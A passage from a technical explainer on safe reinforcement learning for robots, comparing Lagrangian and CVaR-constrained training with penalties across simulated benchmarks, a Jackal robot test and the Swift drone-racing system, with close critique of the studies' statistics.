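To enforce the limit on this cost, they used the Lagrangian version of PPO. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general objective, which combines return and cost in one expression:

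$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \Big[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \big( J_C(\pi) - d \big) \Big]$$

$J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. The weight $\lambda$, or *Lagrange multiplier*, determines how much return one unit of cost cancels. Training repeats three steps:

1. Drive a batch of trips with the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update the policy to increase the return minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
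3. Compare the average cost with the limit and update the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes. Suppose the limit is 5 and the step size is 0.05. If the average cost per trip is 9, the weight rises by 0.2, and the next policy update puts more emphasis on reducing cost. If the average is 3, the weight falls by 0.1, and the update puts relatively more emphasis on reaching the goal quickly. If the fastest policy already meets the limit, the weight falls to zero and training becomes ordinary PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the weight as a price that training learns.

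With the weight held fixed, the method is the same as using a penalty. The term $\lambda d$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises the combined objective also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,(r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary return with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. A designer who knew the right $\lambda$ in advance could include the penalty in the reward and train with plain PPO. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on the cost, and training adjusts $\lambda$ to meet it.

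So those who argue that a well-weighted penalty is enough are largely right about the objective, but a designer still has to find the weight, and the right weight varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives results for fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest weight that left the policy with at least 75% of its unpenalised return was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two. A designer who reused a weight of 30 on the first task would lose much of the performance.

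The two-route street from the first section illustrates an exception. The limit there was one collision in 1,000 trips, and the best policy squeezed past the pedestrian on one trip in ten. The Lagrangian method does not settle on that mixture either. While the weight on a collision is below 192, the vehicle always squeezes past and collides on one trip in 100, so the weight rises. Once the weight exceeds 192, the vehicle always takes the detour and never collides, so the weight falls, at a ninth of the speed. Averaged over many updates, the vehicle squeezes past about a tenth of the time, as the limit requires. But the designer deploys the policy from one moment of training, and that policy may squeeze past every time.

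Neural networks change more gradually than this, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed the same kind of oscillation in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, where policies repeatedly broke the limit during training. The standard update responds to the excess cost that has built up over time. They added responses to the present excess and to how fast the cost is rising, as industrial controllers do (PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce the oscillation, so far tested only in simulation.

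The designer also has to choose a starting weight and a step size. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software library OmniSafe, setting either too high can lead to low reward, and setting them too low can lead to violations. The update also needs an accurate estimate of the cost, which PPO gets from new trips with the current policy. Algorithms that reuse old trips need less driving, but *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) explains that they tend to underestimate future cost and so produce policies that exceed the limit.

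### What the two cars did

Angulo and colleagues tested both trained policies on a separate set of tasks:

| | PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 96.25% | 94.5% |
| Collided | 3.75% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 2% |
| Mean minimum clearance on successful trips | 0.61 m | 0.67 m |

The constraint made almost no difference to collisions, with the two rates only 0.25 percentage points apart. Angulo and colleagues do not give the number of test tasks, but the smallest number that produces all these percentages exactly is 400, which would mean one car collided 15 times and the other 14. With 400 tasks each, two equally safe policies would often differ by more than a percentage point by chance. Even the 1.75-point drop in success is only slightly larger than the expected chance variation.

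Chance also affects training. The same algorithm can produce noticeably different policies for the same task depending on the random numbers it starts from, so researchers usually train several times and report the spread. Angulo and colleagues report no spread, so it is unclear whether training both cars again would produce the same differences.

The clearest difference is that the constrained car kept 6 centimetres more clearance on average. This average covers only successful trips, so it leaves out the 2% in which the constrained car neither arrived nor collided. Leaving them out makes the constrained car look slightly better but probably doesn't explain the difference. If its closest approach on those trips was 10 centimetres, including them would lower its average by only about one centimetre.

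The average clearance is also weak evidence of whether the constraint worked. Both averages are above 0.5 metres, the distance at which the cost begins, so many trips may have had no cost. The constraint acts on the trips that went closer, and the test results do not include the number of those trips or their total cost. Angulo and colleagues do report that PPO violated the constraint more during training, which would matter for a car that learned on a real street.

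They do not state the limit $d$ either, which makes the result hard to interpret. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every policy with the highest possible return breaks the limit, then the best policy within the limit reaches it exactly. This is because a policy below the limit could sometimes behave like the faster, less safe policy and gain return without breaking the limit. In that case, a perfectly trained constrained car is only as cautious as its limit requires. An extra 6 centimetres could mean that the limit was loose, that the unconstrained car rarely came close to obstacles anyway, or that training stopped short of the best policy.

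Angulo and colleagues say that on some of the unfinished trips the constrained car stopped abruptly instead of hitting an obstacle, and they count this as safe behaviour learned from the constraint. That is reasonable in a car park where nothing else moves, but on a road a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that never sets off again has the same fault as the parked cars in the previous section. Angulo and colleagues also conclude that the constraint did not reduce performance, although the constrained car took longer to learn and reached its goal slightly less often.

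The experiment took place entirely in simulation. The 2022 paper by Angulo and colleagues describes the simulated environment as ideal, with no errors in the car's motion or its response to commands. The comparison therefore tests the training objective, not the sim-to-real gap. It supports only the claim that adding a cost for moving near obstacles made one simulated car keep slightly further away from them. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that real systems need safety constraints, though that claim may well be correct.

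### Why the cost favours distance over slowness

The cost grows with speed, so it appears to encourage the car to slow down near obstacles. It hardly does, as some arithmetic that Angulo and colleagues do not include makes clear. Suppose the car spends $N$ steps of length $\Delta t$ near an obstacle, at a constant speed $v$. It covers a distance $D = N v \Delta t$, and without discounting its total cost is

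$$\sum c_t = N v = \frac{D}{\Delta t}$$

A slower car has a lower cost at each step near the obstacle but spends more steps there, so the total cost depends only on how far it drives near the obstacle.

Discounting changes this slightly. Assume a time step of 0.1 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 and one metre of driving near an obstacle, with the discounting starting at the beginning of that metre. At 2 m/s the car needs 5 steps, and at 0.5 m/s it needs 20:

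$$2 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{5}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 9.8 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 9.1$$

Driving at a quarter of the speed lowers the cost by only 7% and takes 15 extra steps, which lose 1.5 points of reward. Passing at 51 centimetres instead of 49 lowers the cost to zero. A car trained on this cost should therefore learn to keep its distance and has little reason to slow down, which fits the result. Angulo and colleagues report no speeds, so it is unclear whether the constrained car also drove more slowly near obstacles.

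A different formula would change this incentive. The table gives the undiscounted cost of the same metre under three formulas, assuming the same time step.

| Cost at each step near an obstacle | At 2 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Speed | 10 | 10 |
| Speed squared | 20 | 5 |

A cost that counts the steps spent near an obstacle, as in the delivery example in the first section, encourages the car to rush past. Squaring the speed makes the slow pass cost a quarter as much as the fast one, which is closer to what Angulo and colleagues wanted. A Lagrangian method would enforce a limit on any of these costs equally well, so a designer would not notice the wrong incentive by checking whether the policy met its limit.

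The formula may also explain the abrupt stops. A stationary car has zero cost even 5 centimetres from a wall. If it has driven into a tight space, every way out adds cost, while standing still loses only 0.1 points of reward per step. It would have to stand still for 80 steps to lose as much reward as it would in a collision. The unconstrained car could also have stopped to avoid a collision, but it reached the goal or collided on every test task, so the added cost of moving probably led the constrained car to stop.

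### Larger comparisons

Other researchers have made the same comparison on many tasks, and their results show whether Angulo's small differences are typical. OpenAI released the first large set of tests, Safety Gym, in 2019. Its 18 environments with constraints combine three simulated robots (a point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot) with three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Hazards surround the robot, and the layout changes every episode so that the policy can't memorise a route.

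Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments and scaled the results so that ordinary PPO scores 1 on each measure. "Excess cost" is how far the finished policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian constraint | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian constraint | 0.331 | 0.018 |
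| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 |

TRPO is another standard training algorithm. Constrained Policy Optimization calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of adjusting the old one. The Lagrangian versions removed about 97% or more of the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the return. Both effects are far larger than Angulo's, partly because Ray and colleagues designed the environments so that speed and safety conflict. Ray and colleagues also left unsafe contact out of the reward for their unconstrained policies, whereas Angulo's unconstrained car had a collision penalty. Safety Gym therefore shows what a constraint adds to a reward that ignores safety, but it can't settle the dispute over penalties and constraints.

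To address that dispute, Spoor and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks from Ji, Zhang and colleagues' *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, using 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. For each cost limit, they compared the best fixed weight with two methods that adjust the weight during training. The table gives their results, averaged over ten training runs, for a point robot that drives past hazards to a series of goals.

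| | Limit 10: return | Limit 10: cost | Limit 25: return | Limit 25: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 5.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Standard Lagrangian update | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| PID update | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |

The best fixed weight and the standard update did about equally well, as the theory predicts. The PID update earned much more reward at the lower limit, but only because its cost was nearly three times that limit. Spoor and colleagues used the same PID settings throughout, and other settings might do better. Across four navigation tasks with two limits each, the standard update kept the average cost within the limit in five of the eight cases, and the other two methods did so in four. Several of the failures exceeded the limit by less than one unit.

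These results partly support the defenders of penalties. A fixed penalty can match a constraint if it has the right weight, but to find that weight Spoor and colleagues tested 25 weights with ten runs each, or 250 training runs per task. The learned weight reached a similar result during normal training. The table also shows that lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the standard update's return on this task by 71%, so whether a policy looks like a success or a failure can depend on a number that the designer may have chosen arbitrarily.

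*CRAX*, a more recent benchmark, includes the comparison that Safety Gym lacked. It runs simulations on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each algorithm ten times on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They tested PPO on the reward alone, with the cost subtracted from the reward as a fixed penalty, and with a Lagrangian constraint. They count a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, so a policy that meets this standard can still have individual episodes with much higher costs.

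| Share of tasks on which the policy was safe | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Reward minus a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

On the easiest level, the penalty worked as often as the constraint. It failed on most of the harder tasks, where the same penalty weight no longer kept the robot's cost within the limit. The Lagrangian weight could keep rising until the policy met the limit. This is good evidence against using the same penalty weight for easy and hard tasks. It is weaker evidence against penalties in general, because subtracting a weighted cost from the reward does not involve the limit of 25, and a larger weight might have kept the cost within it.

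The constrained policies were safe but often slow to earn reward. The Lagrangian version of PPO earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. P3O, an algorithm that raises a penalty while the policy violates the limit, did so in 8 but was safe in only 71% of all combinations. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also rates Lagrangian methods safest overall but reports that they struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

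Safer behavior doesn't always reduce performance that much. In one episode that Tomilin and colleagues plot, an unconstrained point robot drives straight through hazards and reaches 33 goals. A robot trained with another constrained algorithm goes around most of the hazards and still reaches 31. Angulo's car may also have had enough room in most of its tasks to keep further from obstacles without losing much time.

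Tomilin and colleagues measured how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. With two runs, the margin of error on an algorithm's score was about 90% of the score itself. It fell to 40% with three runs, the number Ray and colleagues used, and to 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave similar scores by chance, which made the margin misleadingly small. Ordinary training settings also had a large effect. On the box-pushing task, a tighter cap on how far PPO can change the policy in one update raised the reward of three constrained algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The cost stayed close to the limit under most settings of the Lagrangian algorithms, so their safety is less sensitive to settings than OmniSafe's warning suggests. A difference of two or three per cent between two policies, such as the difference in success between Angulo's cars, could easily come from settings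 like these.

Nearly all of these results depend on the simulator giving the policy clean measurements of its own state and surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four algorithms on camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none learned a useful policy. On the other three, the constrained algorithms earned less reward than before and no longer reliably stayed within the limit.

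## Seven navigation policies compared, and one tested on a physical robot

Physical robots never get the clean measurements that most simulated benchmarks supply, and few studies of constrained training test on one. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven policies in simulation and then ran their own, VIA, on a wheeled robot for 500 trials. Five of the seven policies were trained under a constraint, and two of those five collided more often than either unconstrained policy.

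### The arena and the results

The simulated robot is a TurtleBot3, a small research robot, in a 10 by 10 metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, four fixed and four placed at random. Its policy receives 20 laser distance readings, the distance and direction of the goal, and the previous command, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. A trip ends when the robot reaches the goal, has taken 300 steps, or comes within 40 centimetres of an obstacle, which counts as a collision. The cost is 1 for every step within 50 centimetres of an obstacle and 0 otherwise.

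All seven methods share one reward and one underlying algorithm, TD3, which stores past trips and learns from them repeatedly. He and colleagues trained each method for 7,000 trips with each of five random seeds, then tested the resulting policies on ten fixed pairs of start and goal. TD3 and TD7, an extension that learns from fewer trips, maximise return alone. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the average cost by adjusting a penalty weight during training. WCSAC, CVaR-CPO and VIA limit the cost of the worst trips.

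| Method | Limit on | Arrived | Collided | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | not given |
| TD7 | nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | not given |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | worst trips | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | worst trips | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | worst trips | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

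These percentages probably come from very few trips. Ten test trips for each of five seeds make 50, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%, and the rates for five of the methods are. RCPO's 4.0% would then be two collisions. The figures for TD3 and VIA fit 60 trips instead, which would make VIA's 1.7% a single collision. VIA's row also contains an error, because the paper gives a spread of 4.9 percentage points across seeds, and five non-negative rates that average 1.7% can't have a spread above 3.8.

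So VIA's lead over RCPO could easily be chance. SAC-Lagrangian's 36% is harder to dismiss, since it varied by only 4.9 points between seeds.

### Limiting the worst trips

Like the delivery vehicle in the first section, a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have a few terrible trips. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 on nine trips and 30 on the tenth, where it spends 30 steps squeezed beside an obstacle. The average is 3, well under a limit of 10. Nothing in training spreads the cost evenly across trips. If one layout in ten has a narrow gap that saves a lot of time, the policy with the highest return will go through the gap and use up its whole allowance there.

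A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the worst trips instead. He and colleagues set a level $\alpha$ of 0.9, which means the worst tenth. In the example, the worst tenth is the single trip that cost 30, so the CVaR is 30 and a limit of 10 rules the policy out. The general definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{u}\Big\{\,u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-u)^+\big]\Big\}$$

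where $C$ is the total cost of a trip and $(C-u)^+$ is the amount by which it exceeds $u$, or zero if it doesn't. The best $u$ is the threshold at which the worst tenth begins, also called the *value at risk*. In the example, $u = 15$ gives 15 + 10 × 1.5 = 30. Any other $u$ from 0 to 30 also gives 30, and a $u$ of 40 gives 40, so the minimum is 30.

CVaR still misses disasters that are rare enough. If one trip in 1,000 has a cost of 300 and the others have a cost of zero, the worst tenth of trips averages 3 and the policy passes.

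The tail is also hard to estimate, because most trips carry no information about it. WCSAC takes a shortcut and assumes that costs follow a bell curve, as do Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*. The CVaR then depends only on the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and for the worst tenth it comes to

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.9} \approx \mu + 1.755\,\sigma$$

Navigation costs don't follow a bell curve if most trips cost zero and a few cost a lot. For the ten trips above, $\mu$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 9, so the formula gives 18.8 when the true value is 30. The formula can also overestimate. If one trip in 100 costs 300 and the rest cost nothing, the true value is again 30, but the formula gives about 55. CVaR-CPO and VIA train a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost, so they don't need to assume a bell curve.

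### Why some constrained policies collided more

He and colleagues attribute SAC-Lagrangian's collisions to its limit on the average, which leaves the worst outcomes uncontrolled. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAC-Lagrangian collided on more than one trip in three, which is too often for an average to hide, and TD3, with no limit at all, collided less than half as often. The type of limit also didn't predict how often a method collided. RCPO limited the same average and collided on only 4% of trips, while CVaR-CPO limited the tail and collided on 24%.

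The cost formula is a more likely cause. It adds cost for steps within 50 centimetres of an obstacle, but a collision at 40 centimetres ends the trip, so no further cost accumulates. A robot that drives straight at an obstacle therefore adds cost only during the few steps it needs to cover the last ten centimetres. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was 3.52, with 36% of trips ending in a collision, so the trips with a collision had an average cost of at most 3.52 / 0.36 ≈ 9.8. A policy that collided on every trip at that average cost would still meet an average limit of 10.

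He and colleagues list a limit of 10 for the CVaR methods but don't state the limit for SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO. If it was also 10, both policies finished far below it, and the penalty weight would then fall towards zero, leaving plain TD3. Penalizing a collision for every remaining step of the 300 would have given it the largest penalty of any outcome.

A slack limit explains why a constrained policy might do no better than TD3, but not why it would do worse. The design of the comparison may partly explain that. To keep everything else equal, He and colleagues moved four of the constrained methods from the algorithms they were designed for onto TD3, but kept the settings recommended in the original papers, which may suit TD3 badly. CVaR-CPO, for example, normally learns from trips made with the current policy. TD3 reuses old trips, and Li, Kooij and Spaan found that this tends to produce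 underestimates of future cost.

Training may also have been too short. Angulo's constrained car needed longer to learn than the unconstrained one, and 7,000 trips is not many for a policy that has to learn two things at once. Angulo and colleagues test none of these explanations. They also don't report the average cost of TD3 and TD7, so readers can't check whether the constraints reduced the cost.

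### How far the tail limit explains VIA's result

The best evidence for limiting the tail comes from He et al., who trained VIA at three levels of $\alpha$ and changed nothing else. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit covers the worst 90% of trips, so it is close to a limit on the plain average, and the policy collided on 12.0% of its trips, the same as unconstrained TD7. It collided on 10.0% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.7% at $\alpha = 0.9$.

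This is a cleaner test than the main table, but raising $\alpha$ changes both which trips the limit covers and how strict it is. The average cost of the worst tenth of trips is always at least as high as that of the worst nine-tenths, so the same limit of 10 becomes stricter as $\alpha$ rises. A much lower limit on the average over all trips might have worked equally well, and RCPO's 4% is some evidence for this.

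VIA also doesn't quite enforce the CVaR limit it is named for. After each batch of trips it makes two adjustments:

1. It raises the threshold $u$ if more than a tenth of the trips cost at least $u$, and lowers it if fewer did. Over time, $u$ should settle where the worst tenth begins.
2. It raises the penalty weight if the average cost plus $u$ exceeds the limit, and lowers the weight otherwise.

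CVaR is defined as $u$ plus ten times the average excess cost over $u$. The second adjustment replaces that excess term with the average cost. He and colleagues chose the average because their cost network learns partly from old trips and may misjudge the current policy. They argue that $u$ already carries information about the tail, but this is only partly true. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 on 95 trips and 60 on the other five. The worst tenth of trips averages 30, three times the limit. But $u$ stays close to zero, because fewer than a tenth of the trips have any cost, and the average cost is 3. The sum is about 3, so VIA would lower the penalty weight even though the policy badly violates the limit.

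The paper does not show whether this happened in practice, because it reports the average cost of the test trips but not their CVaR. VIA may well be a good policy, but its result is weaker evidence for CVaR constraints than the paper suggests.

### Checking the network after training

After training, He and colleagues ask what the network would do if its inputs were slightly wrong. They use a published tool called POLAR, and the check runs as follows for each state the robot passed through on its test trips:

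1. Allow every input to be off by up to 0.01 in either direction.
2. Calculate a range of forward speeds and a range of turning rates that together contain every command the network could output for those inputs.
3. Take the lowest, middle and highest value of each range, which makes nine combinations.
4. Simulate each of the nine commands until the next command is due, and check whether the robot would come within 40 centimetres of an obstacle.

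The state passes if none of the nine commands leads to a collision. The *safety rate* is the share of states that pass.

The second step is the difficult one. The simplest approach is to carry an interval through the network layer by layer, but the intervals quickly become too wide to be useful. Suppose two units receive the same laser reading $x$, and the output is $3x - 2x$. If $x$ can be off by 0.01, treating the two terms separately gives an error of up to 0.05, but the true error is at most 0.01 because both terms shift together. POLAR accounts for this shared dependence by writing each unit's output as a polynomial in the input errors, plus a small interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. For VIA, the resulting ranges were narrow, about 0.019 m/s for speed and 0.087 radians (5 degrees) per second for turning.

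The calculation takes about 2.5 seconds per state and nearly four minutes per trip. It also gets less precise as networks grow, so He and colleagues gave all their policies hidden layers of only 26 units, which makes them far smaller than those that process camera images or handle city traffic.

The method proves only that, for any input error up to 0.01 at that state, the command will lie within the two ranges. The collision check that follows tests nine commands, and He and colleagues say it does not prove that the whole drive is safe. The check relies on a simple motion model and a map of the obstacles. It also looks only one command ahead, so a robot heading for an obstacle at full speed can pass the check until just before it gets there.

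Small errors can also add up over a trip. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study an attacker who corrupts a policy's observations a little more at each step, and argue that defences built for single-step errors fail against such an attack. Errors can also accumulate without an attacker. For example, a laser scanner mounted slightly askew would make the robot turn a little too far at every step, onto a course that none of the tested states cover.

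### 500 trials on a Jackal

He and colleagues then put VIA on a Clearpath Jackal, a larger four-wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulated arena.

| | Simulation | Jackal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all trips | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, trips that arrived | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, trips with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

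Of 500 trials, 450 ended at the goal, 40 ended in a collision, and 10 ended with neither. Collisions were nearly five times as frequent as in simulation, but the safety rate did not fall.

Both results can hold because the collision rate is measured per trip and the safety rate per state. The timings for POLAR imply about 91 states per trip. A robot that drove safely for 90 steps and crashed on the 91st on every trip could have a safety rate of 98.9%. In the Jackal's trips that ended in a collision, 9% of states failed the check. Those trips were 8% of the total, so if all trips were equally long, they would add about 0.7 percentage points to the overall share of failed states. The successful trips would add about 0.1, giving an overall safety rate of about 99.2%, as the paper reports.

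For the same reason, the safety rate is a poor way to rank policies. TD3 collided on 15% of its simulated trips and RCPO on 4%, yet TD3 has the higher safety rate, at 98.4% compared with 97.4%. Anyone choosing between them by safety rate would pick the one that collided almost four times as often. The check may still find risks that average cost misses. He and colleagues conclude that it does, because RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate.

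The paper describes the test as a successful transfer from simulation. That is fair if success means that a policy trained on a simulated TurtleBot3 could drive a different, physical robot to its goal nine times out of ten, but the result is much less convincing as evidence of safety. The robot collided once every 12.5 trips on average. No start and goal in the arena can be more than about 14 metres apart, so this means a collision roughly every 180 metres or less if the robot drives fairly directly. He and colleagues attribute the drop in success to sensor noise and motor delays, but the change of robot may also have contributed.

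Two things count in VIA's favour. This study counts coming within 40 centimetres of an obstacle as a collision, so some of the 40 trips recorded as collisions may have ended without contact. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), which also describes a test on a Jackal, counts a failure only within 20 centimetres. The increase over simulation is also uncertain. If the simulated figure is one collision in 60 trips, the true simulated rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, so VIA may have been less safe in simulation than it looked. The 8% is based on many more trips, so it is the better estimate of how often this policy collides.

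Nothing on the robot would have stopped a bad command. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) distinguishes soft constraints, which encourage safe behaviour during training without guaranteeing it, from hard constraints, which replace unsafe actions as they arise. Every constraint in He's comparison is soft, as is an ordinary reward penalty.

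The hardware test also can't show whether the constraint helped. He and colleagues include a picture of a baseline policy on the Jackal coming within half a metre of an obstacle while VIA stays further away, but they don't say which baseline it was or how often it collided. We therefore can't tell whether an unconstrained policy would have collided on 8% of trips in that laboratory or on 30%.

### Other tests on physical robots

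Other recent hardware studies leave the same question open, although some compare constrained policies with each other. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot (ten trials). Some of the policies were trained under a cost limit with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training. These policies met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots. The SPiDR method adds to the cost wherever the varied simulators give different predictions of what will happen next, and its policies stayed within the limit on both robots.

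On the car, the safer policy also earned more reward, because the other one often overshot the target. Even lowering the limit in simulation to zero did not keep the car within the real limit on the track, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met a limit of zero. SPiDR has its own setting, the weight on disagreement, which As and colleagues recommend starting high and lowering through trials on the real robot.

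This is good evidence that a limit met in simulation may not hold on hardware. We can infer little from it about unconstrained training, because neither robot ran an unconstrained policy. The paper by As and colleagues shows the measured costs only in graphs. On the Go1, the cost counts joints near the end of their range and does not measure clearance.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) started with a cautious policy trained in simulation and let a physical race car continue learning from it. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. At every step, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost the cautious policy would incur. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. In five runs with different seeds, the car's average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and its reward roughly doubled.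 The safety guarantee assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the physical car. The hardware results compare the learned policy only with the cautious one, so they show that a car can learn safely with a fallback, but not how badly it would have done without one.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation, using a filter that corrected unsafe actions and a reward for not needing the correction. The finished policy ran on the robot without the filter. Yang and colleagues say that it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would make policies trained without their method fail. This is the most direct claim of a difference on hardware, but their summary of it gives no failure rates. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) compares a constrained policy for standing up with policies trained on hand-written rewards,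 but describes only the constrained policy in the test on the real robot.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report collision rates for both a constrained and an unconstrained policy on the same physical robot or vehicle. He et al. already had the Jackal, the laboratory and a trained TD3 policy, so they could have made this comparison with another 500 trials.

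## Drone racing: from simulation to a physical vehicle on a closed course

Drone racing provides the best evidence that a policy trained for speed in a simulator, with no formal safety constraint, can work on a physical vehicle. Fortune (2019) reported that the winning autonomous drone at a championship in Austin that year took 11 seconds to fly a course that a professional human pilot flew in 6. Four years later, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) described Swift, an autonomous drone that won most of its races against each of three human champions.

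### Swift's reward and its races

Swift is a quadcopter that flies through seven square gates in a fixed order. Each lap is 75 metres, and a race is three laps. Onboard software estimates the drone's position from a camera, an inertial sensor (which measures acceleration and rotation) and a map of the gates. The policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and 4 for its own previous command. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives.

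The reward at each step has four terms:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

The first term rewards the drone for getting closer to the centre of the next gate. The second rewards it for pointing the camera at that gate, because a clear view improves the position estimate. The third discourages fast rotation and abrupt changes of command. The crash term subtracts 5 points if the drone hits a gate or leaves a box around the track. The episode then ends, so the drone can't earn any more reward for progress. Neither the reward nor the 31 numbers include the other drone in the race.

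Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 100 simulated drones at once, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The human pilots had a week to practise on the real track before racing.

| Opponent | Races | Swift won | Swift lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten defeats, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower. The 25 races cover at most 5.6 km, so Swift averaged at least one collision per 700 metres or so. That rate is low enough to win races, but higher than the strictest driving reward examined by Knox and colleagues would allow.

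Kaufmann and colleagues point out that human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift flies for the fastest expected time whether it is ahead or behind.

### Correcting the simulator with real flights

A policy optimised purely in simulation flies badly on hardware, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, unless someone deals with the differences. They started with *system identification*, which means measuring the real vehicle and setting the simulator's parameters to match. They then modelled the error that remained, called the *residual*. The whole procedure went as follows:

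1. Measure the drone. Cameras around the track recorded its exact motion, and Kaufmann and colleagues fitted formulas for lift and drag to the recordings. They also modelled the battery voltage and the firmware that turns the policy's commands into motor signals.
2. Train a first policy in this simulator.
3. Fly that policy on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, with the external cameras supplying its position.
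4. Compare the drone's real accelerations with the simulator's predictions, and fit a model of the difference.
5. Compare the onboard position estimate with the true position, and fit a model of that difference too.
6. Add both models to the simulator and continue training, for a fifth as many steps as before.
7. Fly the new policy with onboard sensors only.

The correction to the dynamics is simple:

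$$a = a_{\text{sim}}(s, c) + a_{\text{res}}(s, c)$$

Here $a_{\text{sim}}$ is the acceleration that the simulator predicts in state $s$ at thrust $c$, and $a_{\text{res}}$ is the average residual from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. Suppose the simulator predicts 30 m/s² in a hard turn, but the real drone's acceleration at those five moments averaged 1.2 m/s² less than predicted. The corrected simulator gives 28.8 m/s².

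Position errors vary from flight to flight, so Kaufmann and colleagues modeled them differently. They used Gaussian processes, which describe a range of plausible error curves instead of a single one. The simulator draws new curves from this range during training, so the policy learns to fly with position estimates that drift as they do on the real drone. A second round of real flights and retraining changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

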